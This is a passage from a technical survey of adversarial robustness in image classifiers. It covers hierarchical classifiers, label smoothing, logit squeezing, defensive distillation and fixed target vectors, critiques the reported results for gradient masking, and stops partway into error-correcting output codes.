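$$P(y \mid x) = P(z \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, z).$$

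The networks train separately, the coarse network on every training picture and each fine network only on pictures from its own category. In the adversarially trained versions, every network trains on attacked pictures.

The CIFAR-10 results below use an L-infinity budget of 8/255. "Flat" is a single ResNet34, and HAR consists of three ResNet10s. "PGD training" means the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues.

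| Model and training | Fine, no attack (%) | Coarse, no attack (%) | Fine, untargeted PGD (%) | Coarse, untargeted PGD (%) | Coarse, worst-case attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, standard | 92.88 | 98.93 | 0.00 | 79.73 | 0.00 |
| HAR, standard | 92.19 | 98.44 | 0.00 | 65.46 | 0.00 |
| Flat, PGD training | 84.31 | 97.49 | 47.65 | 87.40 | 72.00 |
| HAR, PGD training | 79.80 | 95.57 | 43.82 | 86.38 | 79.52 |
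| Flat, TRADES | 79.70 | 95.69 | 48.89 | 88.15 | 79.76 |
| HAR, TRADES | 77.78 | 94.49 | 46.75 | 86.07 | 81.23 |

Splitting the task does not help under standard training. With PGD training, HAR gains 7.5 points under the worst-case attack, but most of this gain may come from the smaller networks. The flat ResNet10 in the loss experiment reached 77.44% with the same kind of training, about two points below HAR. With TRADES, the gain is 1.5 points. Under both training methods, HAR is less accurate on fine classes, with and without an attack.

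On CIFAR-100, the flat model is a ResNet50 and HAR has 21 ResNet10s. Both attacks used 200 steps at 8/255.

| Model and training | Fine, no attack (%) | Coarse, no attack (%) | Coarse, untargeted PGD (%) | Coarse, worst-case attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, standard | 73.21 | 82.57 | 24.94 | 0.00 |
| HAR, standard | 63.49 | 81.24 | 29.27 | 3.30 |
| Flat, PGD training | 58.62 | 69.81 | 37.02 | 24.00 |
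| HAR, PGD training | 48.53 | 66.23 | 29.93 | 24.40 |
| Flat, TRADES | 57.12 | 67.67 | 41.27 | 28.80 |
| HAR, TRADES | 46.62 | 62.49 | 32.36 | 28.90 |

Among adversarially trained models, HAR's gains here are 0.4 and 0.1 points, though Ma, Virmaux and colleagues describe it as a significant improvement. With 1,000 test images, the standard error of each figure is about 1.4 points, so these gains are within sampling error. HAR also lowers clean fine accuracy by about ten points. It gained more than ten points on a subset with 25 fine classes in five groups, but there is no flat ResNet10 for comparison.

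HAR is also larger than the flat model except on CIFAR-10, where it has 14.7 million parameters against 21.3 million. A ResNet10 has 4.9 million parameters and a ResNet50 has 25.6 million. For CIFAR-100, HAR needs about 103 million, four times as many as the flat model. For the 25-class subset it needs 29.4 million, which is still more than the flat model, although the paper states the opposite.

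The product rule may also weaken HAR. Suppose an attacked picture of a dog gets 0.6 for "animal" and 0.4 for "vehicle", so the coarse network is still right. If the animal network gives its top class only 0.3, while the vehicle network gives "truck" 0.9, the products are 0.18 and 0.36, and the combined answer is "truck". The vehicle network was not trained on dogs and can output only vehicle classes. This would explain why attacks through the whole PGD-trained HAR model lowered its coarse accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 24.40%, while attacks on the coarse network alone lowered it only to 29.96%. Anyone who needs just the category could avoid this problem by reading it from the coarse network.

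More recently, Heidarizadeh, Hatfield and colleagues built and attacked a classifier that chooses a category first and then runs only that category's fine network (*Explainable Adversarial Attacks on Coarse-to-Fine Classifiers*, 2025). It covered 393 ImageNet classes in eight categories, such as "bird", "vehicle" and "clothes". The coarse stage was 96% accurate, but DeepFool, an attack that looks for a small successful perturbation, fooled it on every picture with changes averaging 0.45% of the picture's L2 norm. Fooling the fine stage took 0.20%, so crossing categories required a change a little over twice as large, though still small.

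The team's own attack changes which parts of the picture the network relies on. In one example, it moved the network's attention from a car to the person inside, and the prediction changed from "vehicle" to "clothes". The attack made the coarse stage misclassify 87.1% to 99.3% of pictures, depending on the attack budget.

### Choosing the groups

The work described so far uses categories chosen by people. In *On the Coarse Robustness of Classifiers*, Alkhouri, Bak and colleagues instead look for the grouping of classes that gives a particular network the highest coarse robustness, which they define as the average length of the smallest perturbation that moves an image's predicted class out of its group.

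To find a good grouping, they first measure $G(m,n)$, the average L2 perturbation needed to turn class $m$ into class $n$. For groups $S_i$ and $S_j$, they average over all pairs of classes:

$$C(i,j) = \frac{1}{|S_i||S_j|}\sum_{m \in S_i,\, n \in S_j} G(m,n).$$

The separation of group $i$ from group $j$ is $C(i,j) - C(i,i)$, the difficulty of moving from $i$ to $j$ minus the difficulty of moving within $i$. Among groupings for which every such difference is positive, the best has the largest total over all pairs of groups.

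Suppose turning a cat into a dog or a car into a truck takes 0.2 in either direction, and every other change takes 0.3. For the groups {cat, dog} and {car, truck}, $C(i,j)$ is 0.3 and $C(i,i)$ is 0.1, because the formula includes each class's zero distance to itself. The difference is 0.2 for each group, so the total is 0.4. For {cat, car} and {dog, truck}, the total is 0.2. Including the zeros also favours small groups, because zeros make up a larger share of their average.

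Ten classes can be split into four groups in 34,105 ways. To avoid trying them all, Alkhouri and colleagues' search takes the two worst-separated groups, moves the class in one that is nearest to the other into that other group, and repeats. It restarts at random whenever it returns to a grouping it has already tried. On CIFAR-10, it found the best four groups after about 2,000 steps on average.

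The researchers then trained networks on both label levels. They added outputs for the coarse classes and set the target to 0.5 each for the true fine class and the true coarse class. This adds very few parameters; three coarse outputs added 384 to a network of 1.2 million. Training was otherwise standard and used no adversarial images.

| CIFAR-10 groups | Fine labels only | Both label levels |
|---|---|---|
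| Animals; plane and ship; car and truck | 0.216 | 0.396 |
| Plane, car, bird, cat; deer, dog, frog; horse, ship, truck | 0.171 | 0.241 |

The numbers are the average L2 perturbations needed to cross a group boundary. Causing any error in the standard network, trained on fine labels, took a perturbation of 0.149. Even with sensible groups, crossing a group boundary in that network took a perturbation only about 45% larger.

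Part of the improvement in the table comes from how robustness is measured. An attack on the network with both label levels has to make the fine and coarse outputs wrong at the same time, while an attack on the other network only has to change the fine outputs. Alkhouri and colleagues' proof that their training cannot reduce coarse robustness assumes that both networks have the same fine output function, which separate training does not guarantee. Some of the gain looks real, because the perturbation needed for any fine error also rose on CIFAR-10, from 0.149 to 0.192 with the first grouping, though it sometimes fell on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures. None of these networks has been shown to withstand the usual attacks, and an average of 0.396 is below the common L2 budget of 0.5.

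### Robust networks already group similar classes

Adversarial training produces some of this structure without coarse labels. Bai, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models*, removed the nonlinear parts of trained networks, leaving one weight vector per class, and compared the vectors' directions. In adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, the vectors for the four vehicle classes pointed in similar directions, as did those for the six animal classes, and the two groups pointed in nearly opposite directions. This pattern was much weaker in standard networks. Each class's average features in the original, nonlinear networks grouped in the same way.

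Bai and colleagues also found that untargeted PGD almost never made the robust network classify a vehicle as an animal. That result probably overstates the network's protection against such errors, since the worst-case attack in Ma, Virmaux and colleagues' tests caused errors across categories much more often than untargeted PGD did.

Bai and colleagues tested whether stronger grouping improves robustness by adding a penalty that pulls together the outputs for classes in the same group. They took the groups from a network that was already robust, so the method needs no human-made hierarchy. Under AutoAttack, fine accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 46.58% to 47.21% at the best point in training and from 41.90% to 43.21% at the end. Training time per epoch rose by about 1%. The gains are small, and when training stopped affected accuracy far more than the penalty did.

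Jeanneret and colleagues encourage grouping by training a network on broad classes before narrow ones. It first learns the three kingdoms in iNaturalist-H, then each level down to the species. Each new class starts with its parent's weights, and every stage uses adversarial training. With matched settings at 4/255, accuracy under PGD rose from 11.07% to 12.15%, and the average severity of mistakes fell from 3.25 to 3.01 levels. The network also made fewer mistakes overall, so extra mild mistakes cannot explain the lower average.

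The advantage also held under a version of AutoAttack adapted to target parent categories. At 8/255, accuracy rose from 4.97% to 7.08%, though the two models in that comparison had different training settings.

### Image-text models

Because CLIP matches pictures to descriptions, it can classify at any level of a hierarchy, such as "beagle", "dog" or "animal". *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether robustness learned at one level carries over to another. Its baseline is TeCoA, which fine-tunes CLIP on attacked ImageNet pictures using only the fine classes ("base classes"). The paper reports that TeCoA performs poorly on the coarse classes ("superclasses") one level up.

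Their own method trains on several levels at once:

1. Look up the path from each fine class to the top of the class tree, and write a description for each level.
2. Average the features of pictures that share a parent, to represent the parent class.
3. Find one perturbation per picture that raises a weighted sum of the losses at all levels, with the most weight on the finest.
4. Update the model to lower that sum.

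The features are in a hyperbolic space, where distances grow rapidly towards the edge. Broad classes sit near the centre and narrow ones near the edge, which leaves room to separate many narrow classes. The table gives averages over 15 datasets, with AutoAttack at a perturbation size of 1/255.

| Fine-tuning | Fine, no attack (%) | Fine, AutoAttack (%) | Coarse, no attack (%) | Coarse, AutoAttack (%) |
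|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA, fine classes only | 52.62 | 37.62 | 61.80 | 47.20 |
| Class tree, ordinary distances | 53.24 | 38.16 | 68.31 | 55.38 |
| Class tree, hyperbolic distances | 62.14 | 42.72 | 71.68 | 57.13 |

Dong and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that robustness on fine classes fails to generalise to coarse ones. TeCoA was more accurate under attack on the coarse classes than on the fine ones, and it kept 76% of its clean coarse accuracy, compared with 80% for the full method. The full method's lead on coarse classes is 9.9 points both with and without an attack, so TeCoA's main weakness is accuracy, rather than robustness, on the coarse classes, which its training never used.

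Training on the tree with ordinary distances raised coarse accuracy under attack by eight points but fine accuracy by only half a point. Even the full method only narrowly beat the best earlier method on fine classes, 42.72% to 42.18%. For someone who needs coarse answers, the gain over TeCoA is substantial. An epoch took 73 minutes, compared with 70 when the attacks targeted only the fine classes. Making a separate perturbation for every level took 154 minutes and worked less well.

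### When the hierarchy does not match appearance

People usually group classes by meaning, while a network relies on visual features. These groupings mostly agree, but *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"* (2020) describes attacks that changed the prediction to a class with a similar visual pattern and an unrelated meaning. Alkhouri and colleagues' search found a similar mismatch. When the classes were split into three groups, the best separation for their CIFAR-10 network put ships with cats, planes, deer, birds and frogs.

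A network is likely to be less robust under a hierarchy that ignores appearance, because it has to separate images that look alike. In Alkhouri and colleagues' table, arbitrary groups started with lower coarse-level robustness than meaningful ones and gained less from training on both levels. Regrouping classes by appearance would improve the score, but it could also hide the errors that matter. For example, an attack that makes the network mistake a ship for a cat would not count if both classes were in the same group.

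Before training, Dong and colleagues gave 200 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes random parents in the class hierarchy. Accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 44.59% to 43.10%, still above TeCoA's 39.07%. They expect a fully random tree to do no better than no tree, but didn't test one. Testing one would show how much of the gain comes from the hierarchy itself and how much from the other changes to training.

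A hierarchy can also help after training, when a network gives inconsistent fine labels. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024) labels each part of a picture by adding random noise many times and checking whether the answer is stable. If the answers alternate between "rider" and "person", the method can certify the label "human" instead of giving no answer. This label is less specific, so the method's accuracy is not directly comparable with that of a method that must always name the fine class.

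## Softened labels and penalties on confidence

With a one-hot label, cross-entropy keeps falling as the correct class's logit rises further above the others, so training keeps raising the network's confidence. Researchers have tried to stop this by softening the labels or by penalising large or uneven outputs. These changes add little or no computation to training, and some of them gave networks higher accuracy under PGD than adversarial training does, but most of that gain disappeared under better attacks.

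### The logit gap under label smoothing

Label smoothing takes a share $\alpha$ of the probability in a one-hot label and spreads it evenly over all $K$ classes:

$$y^{\text{LS}}_j = (1-\alpha)\, y_j + \frac{\alpha}{K}.$$

With ten classes and a smoothing weight $\alpha$ of 0.1, the true class gets 0.91 and each wrong class gets 0.01. Cross-entropy against a fixed target is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the target. The best gap between the true logit and any other is therefore

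$$\log\frac{0.91}{0.01} = \log 91 \approx 4.51 .$$

In general it is $\log\big(1 + K(1-\alpha)/\alpha\big)$, which is finite for every $\alpha$ above zero.

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, derive this limit from the loss itself. With $M_j = z_c - z_j$ for the gap to wrong class $j$, the smoothed loss is

$$L = \frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{j\neq c} M_j + \log\Big(1 + \sum_{j\neq c} e^{-M_j}\Big).$$

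The second term is the ordinary one-hot loss, which falls as the gaps grow. The first term rises in proportion to the gaps, and its rise eventually outweighs the fall in the second. Setting the derivative with respect to each gap to zero gives every wrong class a probability of $\alpha/K$, which is 0.01 in the example.

| Gap to each of nine wrong classes | One-hot loss | Smoothed loss, $\alpha = 0.1$ |
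|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.797 | 0.977 |
| 4.51 | 0.094 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.0004 | 0.900 |

Trained networks come close to these values. Fu and colleagues measured logits from about −5 to 15 with one-hot labels and from −0.55 to 4.5 with a smoothing weight of 0.1. With a weight of 0.9, the logits ranged from −0.08 to 0.7, and the formula gives a best gap of 0.75.

A smaller logit gap says nothing yet about the distance to the decision boundary. Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, estimate the smallest L-infinity perturbation that turns class $c$ into class $j$ as

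$$\epsilon_L = \frac{z_c - z_j}{\|\nabla_x z_c - \nabla_x z_j\|_1}.$$

Smoothing shrinks the numerator, so it improves robustness only if the denominator shrinks by a larger factor. In the MNIST experiments with smoothing alone, the two effects roughly cancelled and robustness fell very slightly. The estimate also uses only the slope at the original image, so it will be too high if the logits are unusually flat there and steeper a little further away.

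### Other places to put the probability

Goibert and Dohmatob (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing*, keep $1-\alpha$ on the true class and vary where the rest goes. Their targets have the form $(1-\alpha)\,y + \alpha q'$, where $q'$ is a second distribution over the classes:

- Standard smoothing spreads $q'$ evenly over the wrong classes.
- Adversarial smoothing puts all of $q'$ on the class with the lowest logit. This is the choice that raises the loss most.
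- Boltzmann smoothing gives wrong class $j$ a weight proportional to $e^{-z_j/T}$. A temperature $T$ near zero reproduces adversarial smoothing, and a very high one reproduces standard smoothing.
- Second-best smoothing puts all of $q'$ on the most probable wrong class.

Each version amounts to one-hot cross-entropy plus a penalty on the logits:

$$L = -\log p_c + \alpha \sum_{j} (y_j - q'_j)\, z_j .$$

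This holds because $\log p_j$ is $z_j$ minus a constant shared by all classes, and the entries of $y - q'$ add up to zero. Suppose a classifier gives a picture of a cat logits of 5 for cat, 2 for dog and −1 for truck, and $\alpha$ is 0.1.

| Smoothing | Cat | Dog | Truck | Penalty before multiplying by $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 4.5 |
| Adversarial | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 6 |
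| Boltzmann, $T = 1$ | 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.095 | 5.86 |
| Second-best | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 3 |

The adversarial penalty is the gap between cat and truck, the least likely answer. The second-best penalty is the gap between cat and dog, which an untargeted attacker would normally try to close.

On CIFAR-10, Goibert and Dohmatob attacked a ResNet-18 with an iterative version of the fast gradient sign method at an L-infinity budget of 0.05, or about 13/255. Accuracy under attack was 26.5% with Boltzmann smoothing ($\alpha = 0.4$) and 0.3% with one-hot labels. Under a Carlini–Wagner attack, accuracy was 23.1% and 1.5%, but they acknowledge in a footnote that more iterations of that attack would have broken the models.

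Their MNIST results also look like gradient masking. With Boltzmann smoothing and an $\alpha$ of only 0.005, a small network kept 83.5% accuracy at a budget of 0.2 and 83.4% at 0.4. Doubling the budget should have reduced accuracy far more, since no classifier can withstand a budget above 0.5.

### Why PGD fails on a smoothed network

Fu and colleagues ran the most thorough test of label smoothing. They trained a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10 with various smoothing weights and attacked it with PGD at 8/255. Accuracy under attack rose noticeably once the weight passed 0.3 and peaked at 0.9, where the target is 0.19 for the true class and 0.09 for each other class. They then attacked the network trained at 0.9 in other ways and compared it with two adversarially trained networks.

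| Attack at 8/255 | Label smoothing (%) | PGD training (%) | TRADES (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.74 | 86.83 | 84.92 |
| Fast gradient sign method | 67.17 | 56.88 | 64.87 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 74.83 | 51.24 | 55.09 |
| PGD on the logit difference, 20 steps | 74.10 | 50.73 | 53.69 |
| MultiTargeted, 18 restarts | 25.02 | 50.34 | 52.55 |
| Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, 100 steps | 6.86 | 49.35 | 53.15 |
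| ODI, 20 restarts | 0.15 | 49.13 | 52.71 |

MultiTargeted targets a different wrong class on each restart. ODI (Output Diversified Initialization) first moves to starting points that give varied logits, then runs ordinary PGD. It reduced the smoothed network's accuracy from 94.74% to 0.15%. For both adversarially trained networks, accuracy was at most about 2.5 percentage points lower under the strongest attack than under 20-step PGD.

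Two other results in the same experiments point to masking. Twenty steps of PGD lowered accuracy less than a single step of the fast gradient sign method. And when Fu and colleagues made PGD perturbations on an ordinary network and transferred them to the smoothed network, its accuracy fell to 8.15%, far below the 74.83% under PGD with full access to its weights. The PGD-trained network kept 85.15% accuracy under the same transferred perturbations.

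The trouble must come from how the logits vary around the picture, rather than from the underflow that protected the Atzmon defence. Probabilities of 0.19 and 0.09 are too far from 1 and 0 to round to them, and switching to the logit difference, which helped so much in the Atzmon case, made almost no difference here.

Fu and colleagues illustrate this with a one-number input. The attack follows the slope that lowers the true logit, but the rival logit exceeds the true one only in the opposite direction. They say they do not know why smoothing gives networks this shape. One plausible reason is that the smoothed loss rises when the gap between logits is either larger or smaller than the best value, so training holds each picture's logits near a fixed level. The slope close to the picture is then small and a poor guide to the boundary, and an attack works better once it has moved away.

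That would explain which changes to the attack mattered. Fu and colleagues mainly credit the restarts, but Auto-PGD lowered accuracy to 6.86% with only one start, so its large early steps seem to have been enough. Splitting the same total distance into twenty smaller steps instead of ten weakened PGD, raising accuracy from 64.01% to 74.83%. In Fu and colleagues' own attack, accuracy was still falling after 500 steps.

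The attack's starting point also mattered in an L2 test. With a budget of 140/255, the smoothed network kept 37.83% accuracy when the original Carlini–Wagner attack started from the input image, but 8.49% when the attack started from a black image. For the PGD-trained network, the choice changed accuracy by only one percentage point.

### Logit squeezing

Logit squeezing leaves the labels one-hot and penalises the size of the logits. Kannan and colleagues introduced it in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018). In the form that Shafahi and colleagues use, the loss for a batch of pictures is

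$$\sum_i -\log p_{c_i}(x_i) + \beta \sqrt{\sum_i \sum_j z_j(x_i)^2}\, ,$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Unlike label smoothing, it depends on the logits' absolute size and not just on the gaps between them.

Shafahi and colleagues observed that adversarial training shrinks logit gaps and shrinks gradients even more. They hoped to produce the same effect with less computation by shrinking the logits directly. On MNIST at a budget of 0.3, networks trained with only label smoothing or logit squeezing had 0.00% accuracy under 40 steps of PGD. Adding Gaussian noise to the training images raised this to roughly 60% to 85% in most settings, while noise alone gave at most about 23%. Adversarial training still did better, at 93.2%.

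On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the combination appeared to beat adversarial training. The noise in these runs had a standard deviation of 30 on the 0-to-255 scale.

| Training | No attack (%) | PGD on cross-entropy, 20 steps (%) | PGD on the logit difference, 20 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, $\alpha = 0.95$, with noise | 90.70 | 53.93 | 40.68 |
| Squeezing, $\beta = 10$, with noise | 90.49 | 52.30 | 49.73 |
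| PGD training | 87.25 | 45.84 | 46.90 |

Changing the attack's loss lowered the smoothed network's accuracy by 13 points. The squeezed network lost less accuracy from that change, and nine random restarts of the cross-entropy attack lowered its accuracy only to 49.86%. Attacking the logit difference for more steps lowered it further, to 45.33% with 40 steps, 42.36% with 100 and 40.94% with 1,000. Shafahi and colleagues call this decline slight, but it leaves the network less accurate under attack than the adversarially trained one.

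They also confirmed that accuracy fell to 0.00% with an unlimited budget, which rules out a complete failure of PGD but not a partial one. A partial failure can be large. Another of their networks, with a smoothing weight of 0.9, had an accuracy of 33.89% under 20 steps of PGD but 2.04% under one step of the fast gradient sign method.

On CIFAR-100, the reported accuracy under 200 steps of PGD is 26.00% with logit squeezing and noise, and 16.50% with adversarial training. This comparison overstates the advantage of squeezing, because the adversarially trained network was trained on a weak two-step attack.

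Squeezing did poorly in later tests. Mosbach and colleagues, in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018), found that it distorts the loss around each picture and makes PGD attacks harder "without providing actual robustness". They showed this by running PGD with many random restarts and searching over its settings. *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) restarted Auto-PGD five times, with both cross-entropy and the targeted DLR loss, and concluded that penalties on logits are not robust enough without adversarial training.

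### Labels from many people

Label smoothing gives a clear photograph of a ship the same target as a blurred one that could be a plane. It also splits the remaining probability equally among the other classes, so frog gets as much as plane. People's disagreements about a picture's label contain more information, because they depend on how ambiguous the picture is and which classes it resembles.

*Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) introduced CIFAR-10H, a set of such labels for the 10,000 test pictures of CIFAR-10. The team recruited 2,571 people online. Each person sorted 200 pictures, 20 from each class, by clicking one of ten class names whose positions varied. An obvious picture appeared after every 20 as an attention check, and the team dropped the 14 people who scored below 75% on these checks. That left 511,400 judgments, about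 51 per picture. Each picture's soft label gives the share of people who chose each class.

For the robustness tests, Peterson and colleagues took eight network designs that they had already trained on the 50,000 ordinary training pictures. They trained each one further on CIFAR-10H pictures, using either the human labels or one-hot labels, so the two groups differed only in their labels. They rotated which pictures were held out, so that each network was tested on pictures it had not seen.

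They tried two attacks, with L-infinity budgets from 4/255 to 8/255, and reported the results for 4/255. Under the fast gradient sign method, average accuracy was 20.8% with one-hot labels and 24.5% with human labels. Five designs improved with human labels, by up to 12 points, two got slightly worse and one did not change. Under PGD, accuracy was 0% with one-hot labels and 1% with human labels.

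Peterson and colleagues' claim that human labels improve robustness rests mainly on the loss. After the one-step attack, a Wide ResNet's cross-entropy was 4.1 when trained on one-hot labels and 2.2 when trained on human ones, so the typical probability it gave the true class was about 2% and 11%, respectively. They infer that networks trained on human labels take much more effort to attack. But PGD made the network trained on human labels misclassify 99% of the pictures, so those labels made its errors less confident but prevented very few of them.

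Human labels are also only partly soft, because most of the disagreement between annotators was in about 30% of the pictures. When all annotators agree on a picture, its label is one-hot, and the loss again has no minimum at finite logits.

### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation, which Papernot and colleagues proposed in 2015, takes its soft labels from another network:

1. Train a first network with a softmax that divides every logit by a temperature $T$ well above 1.
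2. Record its probabilities for the training pictures.
3. Train a second network on those probabilities, at the same temperature.
4. Use the second network with the temperature set back to 1.

The last step multiplies every effective logit gap by $T$, which makes the network extremely confident even though it was trained on soft labels. For example, if the second network learned probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 at a temperature of 100, the gap after dividing by $T$ was 4.6, so the raw gap is 460. At a temperature of 1, the smaller probability underflows to zero and the cross-entropy gradient vanishes.

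Defensive distillation looked effective until Carlini and Wagner broke it in 2017 with attacks that include the logit-difference loss. Another drawback is that it requires training two networks. Shafahi and colleagues trace the use of label smoothing as a defence to a 2016 chapter by Warde-Farley and Goodfellow, who proposed it as a replacement for distillation that takes less computation.

### Losses on the wrong classes

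One-hot cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the true class. Some methods keep the one-hot label but also control how the remaining probability is distributed among the wrong classes. *Complement Objective Training* (2019) rescales the wrong-class probabilities to add up to 1 and rewards high entropy, meaning an even spread. If a classifier gives the true class a probability of 0.6 and two wrong classes 0.3 and 0.1, the rescaled entropy is 0.56. If the wrong classes get 0.2 each, the entropy rises to 0.69, the maximum for two classes, while the cross-entropy stays the same.

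*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Guided Complement Entropy* (2019) turns this into a single loss, which for one picture is, apart from a constant factor,

$$L_{\text{GCE}} = -\,p_c^{\,a}\, H\Big(\frac{p_j}{1-p_c},\; j \neq c\Big),$$

where $H$ is the entropy and $a$ a positive constant. The guiding factor $p_c^{\,a}$ is small early in training, when the network is still often wrong. As the true class gains probability, the factor grows and the pressure to flatten the wrong classes grows with it.

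These losses are meant to keep any one wrong class from standing out as an easy target. *Complement Objective Training* tests only single-step attacks and leaves stronger ones to future work. Flat wrong-class probabilities could also weaken an untargeted attack without moving any decision boundary, because the cross-entropy gradient then pushes the input towards every wrong class about equally. Targeted attacks, which try one wrong class at a time, would be a fairer test of both losses.

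Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distribution-restrained Softmax Loss for the Model Robustness*, start from a similar observation. On MNIST, the class that a network predicts after an attack is usually the one it ranked second before. Their loss pulls all the probabilities towards an even split:

$$L = -\log p_c + \tau\, d\big(p,\, (\tfrac1K, \dots, \tfrac1K)\big),$$

where $d$ is a distance and $\tau$ its weight. If $d$ is ordinary straight-line distance and there are ten classes, the loss is lowest at $p_c = 0.949/\tau$. With $\tau = 2$ this gives a probability of 0.47 and a logit gap of about 2.1, so the loss works much like heavy label smoothing. With any $\tau$ below 0.949, the best $p_c$ is 1, and the logit gap grows without limit as before.

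Wang and colleagues tested small VGG and ViT networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They report that their loss does better under PGD than both cross-entropy and a variant of cross-entropy made for noisy labels. They plot the results without stating a budget, and they used no attack other than PGD. These results are very weak evidence of robustness, since a smoothed network that had 75% accuracy under PGD turned out to have only 0.15%.

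### Whether any of the benefit is real

The best argument for a real benefit comes from a model in which gradients cannot mislead anyone. Goibert and Dohmatob studied a linear classifier with two classes and independent, normally distributed features. For weights $w$, feature means $\pm\mu_j$ and standard deviations $\sigma_j$, its accuracy under the best possible L-infinity attack is exactly

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\sum_j w_j\mu_j - \epsilon\sum_j |w_j|}{\sqrt{\sum_j \sigma_j^2 w_j^2}}\right),$$

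where $\Phi$ is again the standard normal distribution function. Take two features with means of 1 and 0.25 and standard deviations of 1 and 0.5.

| Weights | No attack (%) | Budget of 0.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), best without an attack | 86.8 | 58.8 |
| (4, 1) | 85.4 | 66.8 |

The second feature is predictive but easy to reverse, like the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues describe. In simulations with 10 and 100 features, adversarial smoothing gave more weight to the features with larger means. Under attack, the resulting classifiers were more accurate than the classifier that performs best without an attack, especially when the smoothing weight was small. Softer labels can therefore move the decision boundary in a way that improves robustness, at least in a linear model.

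In a more recent example, *DeepTrust* (2025) trained Android malware detectors on a mixture of the true labels and a random forest's predictions. Giving the predictions a weight of 0.1 or 0.2 improved detection under attack, while high weights reduced it. The inputs are app features, so the result may not carry over to images. Other recent work uses soft labels in adversarial training. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) describes an advantage over one-hot labels, while *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) finds plain smoothing inadequate for hard examples.

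Some researchers defend these methods on practical grounds. *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness* argues that penalties on logits still help against untargeted or black-box attacks. Fu and colleagues, despite their own results, consider label smoothing worth trying when someone quickly needs a low level of defence. These arguments hold only for attackers who use a standard tool and stop if it fails. Anyone who can run PGD on a network's weights can also run Auto-PGD on them. An attacker without the weights can transfer perturbations from an ordinary network. Such perturbations cut the smoothed network's accuracy to 8.15%.

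Softened labels alone add essentially no robustness to ordinary image networks at 8/255. The result for squeezing with noise is less clear, since 40.94% after 1,000 steps is far from zero. The noise may have enlarged the margins, or a stronger attack such as ODI might remove most of what is left. The effect at smaller budgets is also unknown, because none of these image experiments went below 4/255, which is too large to show whether smoothing has moved the tiny margins of a standard network.

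### What soft labels are still good for

Label smoothing was introduced to improve accuracy on ordinary images, and Fu and colleagues cite evidence that it also improves calibration, the match between a network's confidence and its accuracy. These benefits do not depend on robustness, but they require a small smoothing weight. A weight of 0.1 sets the target confidence at 91%, close to the accuracy of a good CIFAR-10 network. A weight of 0.9, which looked best under PGD, sets it at 19% for a network that is right about 95% of the time.

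Human labels also help on ordinary pictures. When Peterson and colleagues trained networks from scratch on CIFAR-10H, human labels raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on other CIFAR-10 pictures, and from 49.4% to 51.4% on pictures of related but different things, such as zebras for the class "horse". The networks were much less confident when wrong and only slightly less confident when right. Their second choice also matched people's about five percentage points more often.

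The same labels can show which pictures are hard. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, score a picture as 1 minus the share of people who chose its official label, plus the share who chose the most popular alternative. If 60% say "cat", the official label, and 30% say "dog", the score is 0.7. Leading CIFAR-10 models, including adversarially trained ones, erred more often on pictures with high scores. Zhang and Evans suggest letting classifiers decline to answer on such pictures, which would require predicting scores for pictures that nobody has labelled.

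## Fixed target vectors in place of class probabilities

Several methods give each class $k$ a fixed vector $t_k$ and train the network so that its output $g(x)$ is close to the true class's vector, instead of training it to output class probabilities. They then predict the class whose vector is nearest to $g(x)$. The vectors can be strings of +1s and −1s, evenly spread points on a sphere, or audio recordings of the class names.

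These classifiers are closer to ordinary ones than they look. The squared distance to a class vector is

$$\|g(x)-t_k\|_2^2 = \|g(x)\|_2^2 - 2\,g(x)\cdot t_k + \|t_k\|_2^2 .$$

The first term is the same for every class, and so is the last if all the vectors have the same length. The nearest vector is then the one with the largest $g(x)\cdot t_k$, so the classifier is an ordinary network whose last layer has fixed weights. The loss changes more, because squared error reaches zero when the output equals the target, whereas one-hot cross-entropy keeps falling as the logit gaps grow.

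An output exactly at $t_i$ has to move at least half the distance to $t_j$ before the prediction can change from $i$ to $j$. This guarantees a pixel margin of only $\|t_i-t_j\|_2/(2S)$, where $S$ is the largest factor by which the network can amplify a small change in its input. Moving the vectors further apart raises the numerator, but it may raise $S$ too. For example, if every vector is multiplied by ten, the network can fit them by multiplying its outputs by ten, which also multiplies $S$ by ten and changes no decision. Most of these methods control the distances between the vectors but don't constrain $S$.

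### Error-correcting output codes

An error-correcting code represents each message by a string of bits, called a codeword, so that a receiver can recover the message even if a few bits arrive wrong. For a classifier, the message is the class. Here is a seven-bit code for four classes:

| Class | Bit 1 | Bit 2 | Bit 3 | Bit 4 | Bit 5 | Bit 6 | Bit 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | − | + | − | + | − | + | − |
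| Dog | + | − | − | + | + | − | − |
| Car | − | − | + | + | − | − | + |
| Truck | + | + | + | − | − | − | − |

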